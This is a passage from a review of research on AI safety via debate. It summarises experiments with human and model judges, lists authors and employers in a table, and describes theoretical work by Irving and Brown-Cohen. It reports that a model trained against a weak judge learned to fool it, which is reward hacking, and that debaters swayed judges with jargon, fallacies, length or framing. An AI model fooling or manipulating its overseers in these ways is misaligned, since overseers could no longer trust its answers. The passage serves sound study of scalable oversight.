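Work continued at NYU, where Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate hidden stories over several turns, which Radhakrishnan's models had not done (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). Groups with no evident tie to Irving, NYU or Anthropic then began studying debate too.

Some of them asked whether people have blind spots as judges that no training would remove, a question Bowman had left open. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) hid no text from the judges. They had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known technologies in front of people, about half of whom began with a mistaken belief about the subject. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, only a little better than a coin toss, while consultancy made no significant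 difference. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates about detective stories. Both sides had the same facts, but in most debates one side used a trick, such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it accused the real culprit. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one model judge, so an ordinary debater's jargon may do less harm.

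Other groups used models as judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that a critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models on programming and logic problems. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Letting the two sides reply to each other had no measurable benefit, which favours the simpler critique models that OpenAI chose, at least when the verdicts aren't used for training.

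Jacob Pfau and Simon Marshall, who both worked at the UK AI Security Institute, contributed to Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). The paper used repeated sampling as a low-compute substitute for training. In its experiments, adding a critic improved accuracy, but making the critic more persuasive improved it little further.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, DeepMind researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged the answers. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge and its accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy held up for much longer. Training with an answer key gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap, by the kind of calculation Khan and colleagues used. But when critiques had no word limit, the critic won almost every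 time by writing at length. Khan and colleagues had also imposed word limits, after finding that model judges preferred longer arguments. Their result that persuasion favours the truth may depend on such limits.

### Who works on theory and who runs experiments

Irving co-wrote all six of the main theoretical works on debate from 2018 to early 2026, but organisations that never employed him ran most of the experiments.

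| Year | Work | Authors' employers | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues, the original proposal | OpenAI | Theory, with a small model experiment |
| 2019–20 | Barnes and Christiano's physics debates | OpenAI | Human experiment |
| 2022 | Parrish and colleagues' short debates | NYU and others | Human experiment |
| 2023 | Michael and colleagues | NYU, Cohere, Anthropic | Human experiment, some with GPT-4 debaters |
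| 2023 | *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | Anthropic | Model experiment |
| 2023 | Doubly-efficient debate | DeepMind | Theory |
| 2024 | Khan and colleagues | University College London, Anthropic and others | Human and model experiment |
| 2024 | Brown-Cohen and Irving on obfuscated arguments | DeepMind, the institute | Theory |
| 2024 | Kenton and colleagues' weak judges | DeepMind | Model experiment |
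| 2024 | Arnesen and colleagues | NYU | Model experiment |
| 2025 | Buhl and colleagues' safety case | The institute | Theory |
| 2025 | Prover-estimator debate | DeepMind, the institute; later also Berkeley and Texas | Theory |
| 2026 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues on the judge's workload | DeepMind, the institute, Haifa, Rutgers | Theory |
| 2026 | Arcadia Alignment | Arcadia Alignment, the institute | Model experiment |
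| 2026 | Elasky and colleagues | Palaestra Research; one independent | Model experiment |
| 2026 | *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | DeepMind | Model experiment |
| 2026 | Carro and colleagues | Universities in Genoa, Buenos Aires and elsewhere | Human and model experiment |
| 2026 | Liu and colleagues | Brown University | Human experiment |

Theoretical work on debate has therefore moved with Irving from employer to employer much more than experimental work has. Eight of the twelve experiments came from places where he never worked, and five of those eight came from NYU or Anthropic. An experiment needs a set of questions, some judges and access to commercial models, all of which a university can get. DeepMind in turn borrowed much of its 2024 set-up from Khan and colleagues.

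The theoretical work on debate may depend more on Irving's partnership with Jonah Brown-Cohen than on where either of them works. Brown-Cohen co-wrote four of the five theoretical works after 2018 and stayed at DeepMind when Irving moved to the institute. Their paper *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for a computation of *s* elementary steps, a judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate transcript, or about 23 bits for a million steps. Their co-authors included Ilan Newman of Haifa and Mario Szegedy of Rutgers, so the group of theorists was already growing.

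Debate research widened further in the second half of 2026, when at least five more theoretical papers appeared. It is unclear how many of their authors have worked with Irving, but several of the papers question his approach. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single system that has to prove its answer to a weak checker. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) distinguishes whether a claim is honest from whether the whole exchange is safe, since a debater can steer a judge by how it frames true evidence. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should focus on what systems can learn, not only on which answers a judge can verify.
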